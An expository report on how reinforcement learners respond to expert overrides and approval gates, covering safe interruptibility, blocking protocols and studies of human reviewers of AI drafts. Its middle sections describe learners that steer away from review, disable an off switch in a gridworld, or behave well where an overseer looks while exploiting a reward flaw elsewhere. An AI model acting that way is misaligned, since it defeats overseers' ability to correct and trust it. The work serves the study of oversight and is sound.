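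*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code-completion system at Tencent Cloud that learned from the code programmers ended up with. When the system suggests code at the cursor, it records the code before and after that point, then tracks the gap between them until the programmer edits another file or changes the surrounding code. Whatever fills the gap becomes the training target, whether the programmer accepted the suggestion, edited it or typed something else. The data therefore include turns with no acceptable suggestion, which a log of selections would leave out.

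Dong and colleagues used a language model to trim each target to the length of a reasonable suggestion, and further checks removed faulty code and passwords. They also included one empty target for every ten others, to teach the model they were training when to suggest nothing. They trained mainly on 50,000 examples and didn't use the rejected suggestions as preference pairs.

Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The developers kept changing how they prepared the data during that time, so this before-and-after comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from users' final code. A model can also raise its acceptance rate by suggesting nothing in doubtful cases, but the share of all code that came from the system rose too, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the model wasn't just becoming more cautious. Outside users accepted 37.55% of the new model's suggestions and 25.01%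 of the older one's.

Dong and colleagues warn that the final code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick fix the programmer means to replace. Support agents make similar compromises. An expert with ten customers waiting might ignore the candidates and write "I'll look into this and get back to you." That may be the right reply at that moment, but a policy trained on many such replies would learn to stall.

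Dong and colleagues also used fewer of the examples to which the model assigned very low probability, because these often came from programmers pasting in large blocks. That's sensible for code completion, but in the shop the same filter could remove the written replies that contain something the model hasn't learned.

### Expert advice as an extra reward

Experts can also guide a policy by scoring its actions. In a support conversation, the main reward may come only at the end, when the customer either has an answer or gives up. If an expert scores the action at each turn, the policy can learn much sooner which of its actions helped.

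Extra rewards can also distort what the policy learns. If the shop gave a point for every apology, the policy could earn more by apologising five times than by finding the refund. Barlier, Laroche and Pietquin (2018), in *Training Dialogue Systems With Human Advice*, discuss a known way to prevent this. The expert gives each situation $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$, and moving to the next situation $s'$ earns an extra

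$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount on later rewards. Moving into a promising situation earns points, but leaving it costs points, so the policy can't profit from going round in circles. Rewards of this form don't change which policy is best. The difficulty is that experts usually give advice about actions, and finding values for $\Phi$ that express such advice can be as hard as the original learning problem.

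Barlier and colleagues kept the advice out of the policy's estimates of future reward. Their system learns $Q(s,a)$, the total reward it expects after action $a$, only from how conversations turn out. It learns the expert's score for each action, $H(s,a)$, separately, and combines the two when it chooses what to do:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \left[\, Q(s,a') + \alpha H(s,a') \,\right]$$

The weight $\alpha$ is 1 in the first round of training, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. Suppose the expert gives 1 point for asking the user to confirm a request and 0 for moving on, while the system's own estimates are 0.6 for confirming and 0.7 for moving on. In the first round, confirming scores 1.6 and moving on scores 0.7. By round 20, $\alpha$ has fallen to 0.05, so confirming scores only 0.65 and moving on, still at 0.70, ranks higher.

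In companion teaching, Chen and colleagues added the teacher's points to the reward. Barlier and colleagues object that a policy trained that way may be unable to overcome its teacher's mistakes. The method Barlier's group proposes also lets the expert label whole conversations afterwards, when it's easier to see which action caused a failure.

They tested the method on restaurant bookings with a simulated user whose requests the system misrecognised 30% of the time. The "expert" was a set of handwritten rules. For instance, the system should ask the user to repeat a request if the speech recogniser's confidence was below 0.3, and to confirm it if confidence was between 0.3 and 0.7. The policy gained 1 point for following the advice and lost 1 point for ending the conversation. They used the advice to train the policy, not to filter its output.

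Averaged over 20 runs, the policy with advice did better than one without it at every stage of training. It also seemed to end up better, possibly because the advice led it to explore more useful conversations. With little data, though, following the rules directly worked best. A shop with good rules and few conversations might therefore do better to start that way.

The penalty for ending conversations initially made them too long. After about 300 training conversations, they became much shorter, which Barlier and colleagues take as evidence that the method is robust to bad advice. But this is only one example, and the shrinking weight given to advice would eventually have made almost any advice irrelevant. That is useful when the advice is only meant to speed up learning, but not when it is a rule the shop always wants the policy to follow, such as not promising customers £20 that the shop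 doesn't owe them.

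## How a learning system responds to being overruled

Suppose the shop's experts replace the £20 promise almost every time the system drafts it. The shop hopes that the policy will stop drafting the promise and won't drift towards conversations that no expert reads. Overrides guarantee neither outcome, because learning algorithms differ in how they treat a mismatch between the reply the policy proposed and the one the customer received.

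### The policy proposes, and something else may happen

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out what several common algorithms do with that gap. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where a policy picks an action in each situation, receives a reward and moves to a new situation. The standard model assumes that whatever action the policy picks actually happens. Their version, the Modified-Action Markov Decision Process, adds an action selection function,

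$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

which is the probability that action $a$ happens in situation $s$ when the policy is $\pi$. In the shop, this function describes the expert. If she replaces a risky reply with the correct one nine times in ten, and never touches a correct one, then

$$P_A(\text{risky}) = 0.1\,\pi(\text{risky}), \qquad P_A(\text{correct}) = \pi(\text{correct}) + 0.9\,\pi(\text{risky})$$

Because the function takes the whole policy as its input, it can also describe an expert who reads more closely after a week of bad drafts, or a supervisor who examines the model's internals before letting it act. The same framework covers a robot that can't make certain movements because of a worn joint.

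Without overrides, the usual learning objectives all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt show that these objectives can lead to different policies when someone changes the system's actions.

**Reward maximisation** means searching for the policy that collects the most total reward. Evolution strategies do this by making random changes to a policy and keeping the ones that raise its score. The score includes the effects of the overrides, so those effects influence which changes are kept.

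**Bellman optimality** is the objective behind Q-learning. As in companion teaching, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted maximum value available in the next situation. That maximum is taken over every action, including those an expert would replace. Because the calculation doesn't include $P_A$, the solution is the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

**Policy value** objectives replace the maximum with the value of the next action, which can be defined in two ways when there are overrides. The *virtual* policy value uses the action the policy would propose, and again leads to the policy that ignores overrides. The *empirical* policy value uses the action actually taken, so it includes the effect of overrides later in the conversation but not of any override of the present action. The Sarsa algorithm has both versions.

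A learner can respond to overrides by moving toward situations where overrides are rarer, or by changing its proposals so that they don't trigger one. Langlois and Everitt call the first an adversarial state incentive and the second an adversarial policy incentive.

| Objective | Example | Motive to seek situations with less review | Motive to shape proposals around the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
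| Reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | Yes | Yes |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | No | No |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | No | No |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |

Here, a "motive" to avoid review means only that training favours policies that avoid it, which can happen even if the policy has no concept of an expert. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that most trained policies are frozen, so the training process would adapt if their actions began to have different effects, but the policies themselves would not.

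### A reviewed topic and an unreviewed one

Suppose a customer writes to the shop about both a refund and a delivery, and the policy has to choose which to deal with first. An expert reviews every reply about refunds but none about deliveries. The customer rates the conversation afterwards, and the rating is the reward.

On the refund topic, the risky reply promises money that the shop doesn't owe. It earns a rating of 10 because the customer rates it before finding out the money isn't owed. The correct reply earns 4. The expert replaces the risky reply with the correct one nine times in ten. The delivery topic earns 6. For simplicity, later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

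A reward maximiser compares what each plan really brings in. Proposing the risky reply earns

$$0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$$

on average, and proposing the correct one earns 4. Both are below 6, so the reward maximiser steers the customer to deliveries and away from the expert. If a customer insists on discussing the refund, it proposes the risky reply, since 4.6 is more than 4.

A Q-learner values the refund topic at 10, the value of the best reply available there, so it stays with refunds and proposes the risky reply every time. It earns 4.6 on average when it could have earned 6. The shortfall never corrects the estimate because the learner records each reward accurately, with 4 for the *correct* reply when the expert steps in and 10 for the risky reply when it gets through. Virtual Sarsa ends up with the same policy.

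Empirical Sarsa values the refund topic at 4.6 and, like the reward maximiser, moves to deliveries. The two behave differently if an override lowers the rating more. Suppose the expert stops correcting risky replies and instead passes those customers to another department, which earns a rating of 0, and the delivery topic earns only 3. The risky reply now earns 1 on average. The reward maximiser switches to the correct reply, stays with refunds and earns 4. Empirical Sarsa would still propose the risky reply on refunds, so it values the topic at 1 and moves to deliveries. The Q-learner stays with refunds, proposes the risky reply and earns 1.

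So a learner that takes account of overrides isn't always worse. In this second version, the reward maximiser is the only learner that drafts what the shop wants, and it does so because being overruled lowers its reward. Earlier, when the expert quietly corrected its replies, a risky proposal didn't lower its reward.

### Putting the correction into the training

A Q-learner has no motive to avoid the expert, which sounds like what people who favour approval gates are after. But the risky draft is still there. On the day the shop ends its review, the policy goes from sending the false promise to one refund customer in ten to sending it to all of them, with no change in the policy itself. (Companies that automate in stages face this problem at every stage.)

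An acceptance rate of 10% on refund replies would at least have warned the shop. With the reward maximiser, the warning is weaker because the log contains few refund conversations and therefore few overrides. The shop could easily take this as a sign that the policy is ready to work alone.

To remove the draft, the shop must include the expert's correction in the reward or the training targets. The obvious change to the reward is to replace the customer's rating with the expert's judgement, so that the risky reply scores 0 wherever it appears. The Q-learner then ranks the correct refund reply first, with a score of 4. But the refund topic is now worth only 4, so every learner steers towards deliveries, which are worth 6. They would do this even if no expert were reading, because the ratings undervalue an honest answer about refunds. If the shop also raises the correct reply's score to 8,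 all four objectives lead to the refund topic and the correct reply, whether or not anyone is reviewing.

Supervised fine-tuning on the expert's reply, or training on a preference pair that ranks it above the draft, changes the draft's probability directly, without relying on the customer's rating. But neither method creates an incentive to favor one topic over another, so a shop that also trains on ratings would still need to get the ratings right.

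Deleting the conversations in which the expert intervened would keep overrides out of the training data, but it can badly bias what remains. In the example, the only risky replies left in the log would be the one in ten that she let through, each rated 10. Even a reward maximiser trained on that log would learn to value refunds at 10.

### What the log counts as the action

Q-learning ignores overrides only if the log records the action actually taken. Many systems could just as easily record the agent's proposed action and attach the customer's rating to that. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, in general, the replacement then becomes part of the environment from the learner's side, because replacing an action changes the next situation and the reward.

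In the shop, the risky proposal would then have a value of 4.6 and the correct one 4. The Q-learner would value refunds at 4.6 and leave them for deliveries. With the same algorithm and expert, using a different column of the log creates an incentive to avoid review.

Developers can use this choice deliberately. Suppose the shop's messaging channel cuts off every reply after 300 characters. The shop wants the policy to adapt to the limit by writing shorter replies, but not to adapt to the expert by avoiding her. It could log the truncation as something that happened to the proposal, and the expert's override as a different action. Langlois and Everitt note that this works only when the change depends on what the policy proposes in the current situation. That condition isn't met if an expert reads more closely because of last week's drafts.

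### Four learners in three small worlds

Langlois and Everitt checked their analysis with programs, rather than people, as the overseers. The overrides affected training because they changed the actions and rewards that the learners saw.

In the first test, the learner chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the learner acts in reality, an overseer runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the overseer aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3 points.

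All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same policy. The last column below follows from the rewards.

| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
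| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

A policy that chose reality and always worked honestly would average a reward of 1.8. Because of how the program broke ties, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa began with that policy. Training moved them away from it even though their reward fell.

Evolution strategies found the policy that developers should worry about most, one that behaves well wherever the overseer is looking and exploits the flaw in the reward elsewhere. It needed far more training data than the other algorithms to find it. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their very poor scores, because they make the flaw obvious to the overseer. That seems right, as long as someone treats frequent overrides as evidence about the reward and doesn't just keep overriding.

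The other two tests came from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small puzzles for studying safety problems. In one, an overseer may stop the learner on its way to a goal, but the learner can first take a detour to press a button that disables the off switch. In the other, the learner can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which random moves replace most of its actions. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A learner either accounts for changes to its actions or ignores them, whether they come from a legitimate overseer or from the whisky, unless the developers treat the two differently.

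*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed this difference to whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following ("on-policy") or another policy ("off-policy"). Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy. The detail to check in a real system is whether its estimates of future reward use the proposed action, the executed action or the best available action.

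### Safe interruptibility

This work builds on *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), which examines how people could stop a learning robot without teaching it to avoid being stopped. In the paper's example, a robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. An attempt to fetch a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting. Because the interruptions have become part of the task the robot learns from, it learns to stay indoors, which its owner never wanted.

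Their first step was to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of something the world does to the robot. When the person presses the button, the robot follows an interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as "stop moving". The resulting behaviour is a mixture:

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $I(s)$ determines whether to interrupt in situation $s$, and $\theta_t$ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. An expert's override fits this form, with her reply as the interruption policy.

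A learner is safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, the policy it learns approaches the one that would be best with no further interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa, which learns from the actions actually taken, doesn't. They also prove that a slightly modified version, virtual Sarsa, has the property because it updates its estimates using the action its own policy would have taken next. Langlois and Everitt later extended the Q-learning result to overrides that depend on the policy in any way.

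Safe interruptibility can't be the shop's only requirement, because by definition it means the policy becomes what it would have been without the expert. If the reward is the customers' ratings, that policy is to promise £20. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has already designed a correct reward, in which case everybody wants the uninterrupted policy, but a shop uses an approval gate largely because it doesn't trust its reward yet.

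Orseau and Armstrong also apply the idea to an agent far more capable than one that learns a small table of values. This idealised agent eventually learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, and they prove that it too can be safely interruptible, in a slightly weaker sense that averages its performance over time. They present it as a counterexample to some writers' argument that a very intelligent agent would resist being switched off because it would lose reward. The proof shows that great learning ability doesn't by itself imply resistance to interruption, but developers couldn't build this agent because no computer could run it.

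"Safely Interruptible Agents" also mentions a case where ignoring interruptions would be unhelpful. If an operator switches the agent off at 2 a.m. every night, the agent should finish or pause its work beforehand. Similarly, if the expert's shift ends at 5 p.m., a customer-support dialogue agent that ignores this might start a complicated refund at 4:55.

### Blocking actions for any kind of learner

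An engineer who can't choose the learning algorithm can still control what passes between the learner and the world. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) call a program that does this a protocol program. It can change the learner's actions before they reach the world, and the situations and rewards before they reach the learner, without needing to know how the learner works internally.

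In one protocol for dangerous actions, a learner on a grid tries to step into a lava pit, which carries a 200-point penalty. The person blocks the move before it happens. The program then sends the learner a signal that it is still on the same square and has lost at least 200 points, with no sign that a person was involved. The program also stores each blocked move, and once it has stored all the dangerous ones, it can take over the blocking from the person.

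Abel and colleagues show that such a program can keep any chosen set of actions from ever happening. They also ask what a person with imperfect knowledge can safely block. Suppose the expert estimates the value of every reply, and no estimate is off by more than $\beta$ points. If the program blocks only the replies she rates more than $2\beta$ below her top-rated one, it never blocks the best reply. Her estimate for the best reply can be at most $\beta$ too low and her estimate for any other at most $\beta$ too high, so the best reply can't fall more than $2\beta$ below the top.

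Some bad replies get through, but none is more than $4\beta$ worse than the best. With $\beta = 1$, suppose the best reply is worth 8 and the expert estimates it at 7, her highest estimate. The program blocks every reply she estimates below 5. A reply worth 4 that she overestimates at 5 gets through, though it is 4 points worse than the best. The paper states this bound for the learner's whole future performance, but the proof covers only one bad action followed by perfect ones. A policy that made such a mistake in each of five turns could lose up to 20 points.

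In their experiments, programs blocked the actions, and each block carried a penalty that trained the learner. In *Catcher*, a simplified version of *Pong*, the dangerous action was moving the paddle above a speed limit. Over 400,000 actions and 16 trials, the unprotected learner nearly caught up with the protected one, but its total score was around five times worse. In a taxi game, the program blocked attempts to drop a passenger at the wrong place, with a penalty of 0.01 points each time. Two algorithms learned faster as a result, one of them much faster.

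These are simple games, and nobody tested what the learners would do once the blocking stopped. The protocol has one clear advantage over a silent override because it penalizes the action the learner tried. In the shop, the program would block the risky reply, deduct 10 points and ask for another draft. A learner that can observe this would soon do better with the correct reply, which earns 4 points.

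The penalty can also drive a learner away from the reviewed topic. Early in training, the policy might draft the risky reply half the time. If the expert blocks it every time, the value $V$ of the refund topic under that policy is

$$V = 0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times (-10 + V)$$

which gives $V = -6$. A learner that judges the topic by its current drafts would flee to deliveries, possibly before it had learned the correct refund reply. A Q-learner would be less affected, because it judges the topic by the best reply it knows. So the protocol runs with any learner, as Abel and colleagues say, but it doesn't teach every learner the same lesson.

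### The condition that blocked replies sometimes go out

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa require that the learner try every action in every situation infinitely often, and that the action take effect each time. An approval gate makes this condition hard to meet because it blocks some actions. In the shop's example, the expert met the condition by letting through one in ten risky replies, but this put the customers who received them at risk.

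Suppose the expert replaces every risky reply. A Q-learner that records executed actions then gets no more data on what the risky reply earns, so its estimate of that reply's value stops changing. If the estimate started at 0, the policy proposes the correct reply, but if it started at 10, the policy keeps proposing the risky one forever. The more reliably the expert blocks risky replies, the more the policy's drafts depend on its estimates from before she stepped in. Langlois and Everitt warn that the usual remedy, having the policy occasionally pick random actions, may not help because the overseer can block those too.

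Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by deliberately making interruptions unreliable. The cap $\theta_t$ starts below 1 and only approaches it over time. Under one schedule they prove sufficient, with its constant set to 1, an interruption still fails 1% of the time in a situation the learner has visited 10,000 times. A smaller constant would reduce but not eliminate the failures. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) keeps the same kind of cap when it extends the idea to several agents learning together.

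No shop would accept a "replace" button that still sends the false promise to one customer in a hundred to meet a theorem's conditions. The expert can instead score the draft she has just replaced, which gives the learner a value for the risky reply without any customer reading it. This is another reason to include the correction in the reward.

The proofs also assume a table with a separate entry for every pair of situation and action. This is practical for a grid with a dozen squares, but a support conversation has far too many possible replies, and training a language model on one reply also changes its probabilities for many others. Even in small worlds, empirical Sarsa may have no policy to converge to. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which the overseer steps in only when the policy is certain to pick a particular action. That action looks best whenever the policy is less than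 certain to pick it, but once the policy is certain, the override makes another action look better.

### Which objective does language-model training resemble?

Developers who apply reinforcement learning to language models mostly use policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) says these methods usually aim to find the policy with the highest expected reward. In theory, then, they maximise reward, which is the objective that creates both motives to get around an overseer. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists policy gradients among the methods that are not safely interruptible, but adds that a simple modification sometimes fixes this. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safe.

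A learning algorithm's stated objective doesn't settle how it will behave when it is overruled. Langlois and Everitt compared REINFORCE with other algorithms on a choice between three options worth 1, 0 and −1, with an overseer that favoured whichever options the policy gave low probability. Evolution strategies learned to put most of their probability on the worst option and earned 0.55. Q-learning ignored the overseer, always proposed the best option and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its proposals about evenly between the best two options and earned −0.54, so it neither maximised reward nor ignored the overseer. They left a full account of its behaviour to later work.

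In the shop example, a technical choice unrelated to oversight can reverse what the policy learns from being overruled, which helps explain why its response is hard to predict. Suppose the policy drafts the risky and the correct refund reply equally often, and the developers apply REINFORCE to the replies that customers actually received. After the expert's overrides, 5% of those replies are risky and rated 10, and 95% are correct and rated 4. If each update uses the raw rating, the average push on the risky reply's score is −1.65, and the policy drafts that reply less often. If each update first subtracts the average rating of 4.3, as developers commonly do to steady training, the push becomes +0.285, and the policy drafts the risky reply more often.

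The choice of topic is more predictable. REINFORCE credits that choice with the rating the conversation actually received, which averages at most 4.6 for refunds and 6 for deliveries. It therefore pushes the policy towards deliveries, regardless of which reply the log records.

Much language-model training doesn't have this form. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO, when applied to logged replies one at a time, give an earlier turn no credit for influencing what the customer does later. T-Tech's claim-level reward scored answers to old conversations, and no operator overrode the model during that training. The incentive to avoid review should be strongest where developers train on the outcomes of whole live conversations in which experts intervene. This is an inference from the mathematics, since none of these studies trained a language model while a person was overriding it.

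*PACT* (2026), a method for training agents that operate software through its graphical interface, comes close to what the shop needs. It applies a policy gradient to the agent's own attempts and handles corrected actions through a separate objective, which raises the probability of the corrected action relative to the wrong one, given the same reasoning. It also avoids penalizing the parts of a plan that agree with a reference solution when the agent makes a wrong click. In the shop, that would mean keeping "check the refund rule" while correcting the promise of £20. *PACT* shows how a correction can become a training target, but its corrections come from reference solutions, so it doesn't show how the agent would respond to a live expert.

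There is some evidence that the danger also arises in practice. In Saunders and colleagues' *Road Runner* experiment, the learner got past the Blocker. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight, though it attributes this partly to the model's earlier training.

Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt, also argue that the diagrams he and Langlois used to identify motives are reliable only if the other parts of the system don't adapt. This doesn't affect the results about which policy solves which equation, because they don't rest on the diagrams. But the worked example assumed that the expert replaces nine in ten risky replies whatever the policy does, and a person who has approved 200 good drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully.

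## How well experts check the replies put before them

An approval gate can stop the £20 promise only if the expert notices it. With ten customers waiting, she may click "send" before reading the whole draft. The customer then sees the promise, and the shop's log records the reply as approved by an expert.

Most research on how well people check AI drafts comes from medicine, and it studies experts only as a check on the system's output. At most, their decisions affected what patients read. Nobody retrained a model on the experts' selections or edits, although some developers rewrote a model's instructions after clinicians complained. The effect of a missed error on the next model can therefore only be inferred from the training methods.

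### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. A person makes a commission error by following bad advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error by failing to act because the system didn't prompt them. The shop's expert makes a commission error if she sends the £20 promise with the refund rules open on her screen, and an omission error if she never opens the payments ledger because no candidate reply mentions it.

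Dratsch and colleagues tested how often radiologists would catch planted errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
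|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a bad suggestion. These figures don't show how they would have done without a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in another simulation, with 223 healthcare professionals, wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than their baseline without it. It adds that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. The shop's expert should therefore be better at catching the £20, which she can look up in the rules, than a wrong claim about how a particular bank handles refunds.

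An unchecked approval trains the model on its own mistake. Suppose the shop's scoring model predicts that the expert will choose the overpromise 66.5% of the time. Under the softmax choice model, the overpromise's score gets a push of −0.665 whenever she picks the correct reply instead, and +0.335 whenever she lets the overpromise through. If she catches it with probability $c$, the average push is

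$$-0.665\,c + 0.335\,(1-c) = 0.335 - c$$

If the expert catches an overpromising reply only 25% of the time, training makes the model more confident in that reply. If she catches it 80% of the time, training lowers its score, but only until the predicted probability that she lets it through reaches the actual rate of 20%. The model learns to predict what she does, including her lapses, and a critic trained on the same log would learn them too.

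### Keeping too much of the draft

An expert who does edit a reply may still stay close to the original text, which psychologists call anchoring. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, contains signs of this. In a 2024 pilot by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians with access to drafts sent significantly longer replies. In examples, they changed the substance but kept the draft's pleasantries. A longer or politer reply isn't necessarily worse, but a wrong detail could survive editing in the same way.

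Suppose the draft reads "We will refund you today and add £20 for the inconvenience", and the refund isn't due until 17 March. The expert notices the £20 but not the date, and deletes the last six words, leaving "We will refund you today." Supervised fine-tuning on her edit teaches the model to promise a refund today. Both texts in the preference pair contain "today", so training on the pair does little to make that word less likely. A reward based on the amount of editing would rate this draft above a truthful one in which she changed ten words for style. Anchoring also makes it less plausible that the person has some minimum chance of turning any draft into the best reply, which Misra and colleagues assume in their analysis of learning from edits.

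Experts don't always anchor on a chatbot's output. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, a classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who hadn't. The notes also showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. A test like this could miss a few badly misled physicians, but it is evidence against wholesale copying. The physicians also saw the patients themselves, whereas an expert who approves refund replies may have little to go on except the conversation and the draft.

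### Little time, and nothing on the screen to catch

Experts can spend less time checking each reply when the queue is long, and the record won't show this unless the developers log reading times. If refund questions pile up on Monday mornings, for example, experts will check refund replies least carefully, and the errors in the training data will cluster around refunds. Collecting more data under the same conditions won't average these errors out. Developers could give very fast approvals less weight in training, but this would also reduce the weight of some replies that experts approved quickly because they were obviously right.

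Missing information is harder to catch than a false statement. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, explains that the reader has to recognise something that isn't there. Suppose the customer with the boots mentions that she has closed the bank account she paid from. All three candidates ignore this, and the best one says her refund will arrive by 17 March. An expert who judges the candidates by what they contain will probably approve that reply.

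Supervised fine-tuning then raises the probability of every word in the reply, and of ending the reply there. The preference pairs don't correct the omission, because none of the candidates mentions the account. The omission is also harder to find later than a false sentence would be, because someone reviewing the log can't find it by searching for false claims. They would have to reread the customer's message and think about what she needed.

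### What an acceptance rate can hide

Suppose a share $e$ of the system's drafts is bad, and the expert approves every good draft and catches a share $c$ of the bad ones. Her acceptance rate is then $1 - ec$, so very different combinations of $e$ and $c$ can produce the same rate.

| Share of drafts that are bad | Bad drafts the expert catches | Acceptance rate | Bad replies among those approved |
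|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | 90% | 0% |
| 20% | Half | 90% | 11% |
| 40% | A quarter | 90% | 33% |

A shop in the last row would be fine-tuning its model on "good" replies, a third of which are bad. A shop can't tell from the log alone which row it is in. To find out, it needs to plant errors, as Dratsch and colleagues did, or have other people judge the replies after the expert has finished with them.

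### Google's guardrailed AMIE

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for interviewing patients. This version asks about symptoms but leaves any diagnosis or treatment advice to a physician. A second program screens each message for such advice and can rewrite it up to three times before the patient sees it. After the interview, AMIE writes a structured note and drafts a message to the patient.

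A physician reviews the case later in an interface called the clinician cockpit, which shows the conversation, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. So the physician must approve the diagnosis and plan, but not the interview.

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times: once with AMIE, once with a physician who had only a few years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Both groups of clinicians also had to avoid giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing which of the three had done each interview. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Independent physicians who had the correct answers for each scenario rated the notes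 and messages before and after editing.

| Measure | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Overseer saw no clinically significant reason to edit the message | 55.0% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Overseer's edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 80.0% | 83.3% |
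| Raters judged the overseer's decision appropriate | 50.0% | 40.0% | 28.3% |

The overseers saw a clinically significant reason to edit the plan in half of AMIE's notes and the message in 36.7% of cases. They often added a missing test or a more urgent referral, so they caught some omissions. Vedadi and colleagues also report that the overseers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up.

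The overseers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. The results for treatment and follow-up plans were mixed, as the edits tended to improve AMIE's follow-up recommendations but worsen its choice of tests. The raters thought that overseers had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43.3% of cases. The acceptance rate was 93.3%, but decisions were appropriate in only half of the cases, so the high acceptance rate was little evidence of good decisions.

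Some of this may be unfair to the overseers. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, which left them less to improve than the clinicians' notes did. The overseers had no training in the task and didn't know which tests an actual clinic could offer. They sometimes edited with billing or a later reader in mind, which the raters may not have valued. But *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a similar result from a randomised study, in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed well by itself.

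Editing changed the quality of the diagnoses in 17 scenarios, and in 13 of them it made the diagnoses worse. Developers who built preference pairs by treating each edited note as better than AMIE's draft would mislabel those 13 pairs. Vedadi and colleagues did not train a model on these edits, and 17 is a small number. But experts' edits are clearly not always improvements, even when the experts are physicians with a median of 12 years' experience who believe the changes matter.

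Overseers could not fill gaps in the interviews by editing. AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that the scenario writers listed, more than either group of clinicians did. A good clinician wouldn't necessarily ask about all of them. But if AMIE failed to ask about a symptom that mattered, the overseer had to notice the omission and order a follow-up consultation. Overseers ordered follow-ups in only 6.7% of cases.

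Overseeing AMIE took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The overseers still found that reviewing and editing took considerable effort, partly because AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'.

### One hundred patients and no stops

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with real patients at a Boston clinic. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an upcoming urgent care appointment described their symptoms to AMIE, which suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation live through screen sharing and could interrupt, but didn't approve messages before they appeared.

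The supervisors could stop a conversation for any of four reasons: an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, serious distress caused by the chat, potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient. They never stopped one, but in three cases a supervisor said something to the patient. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and the third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

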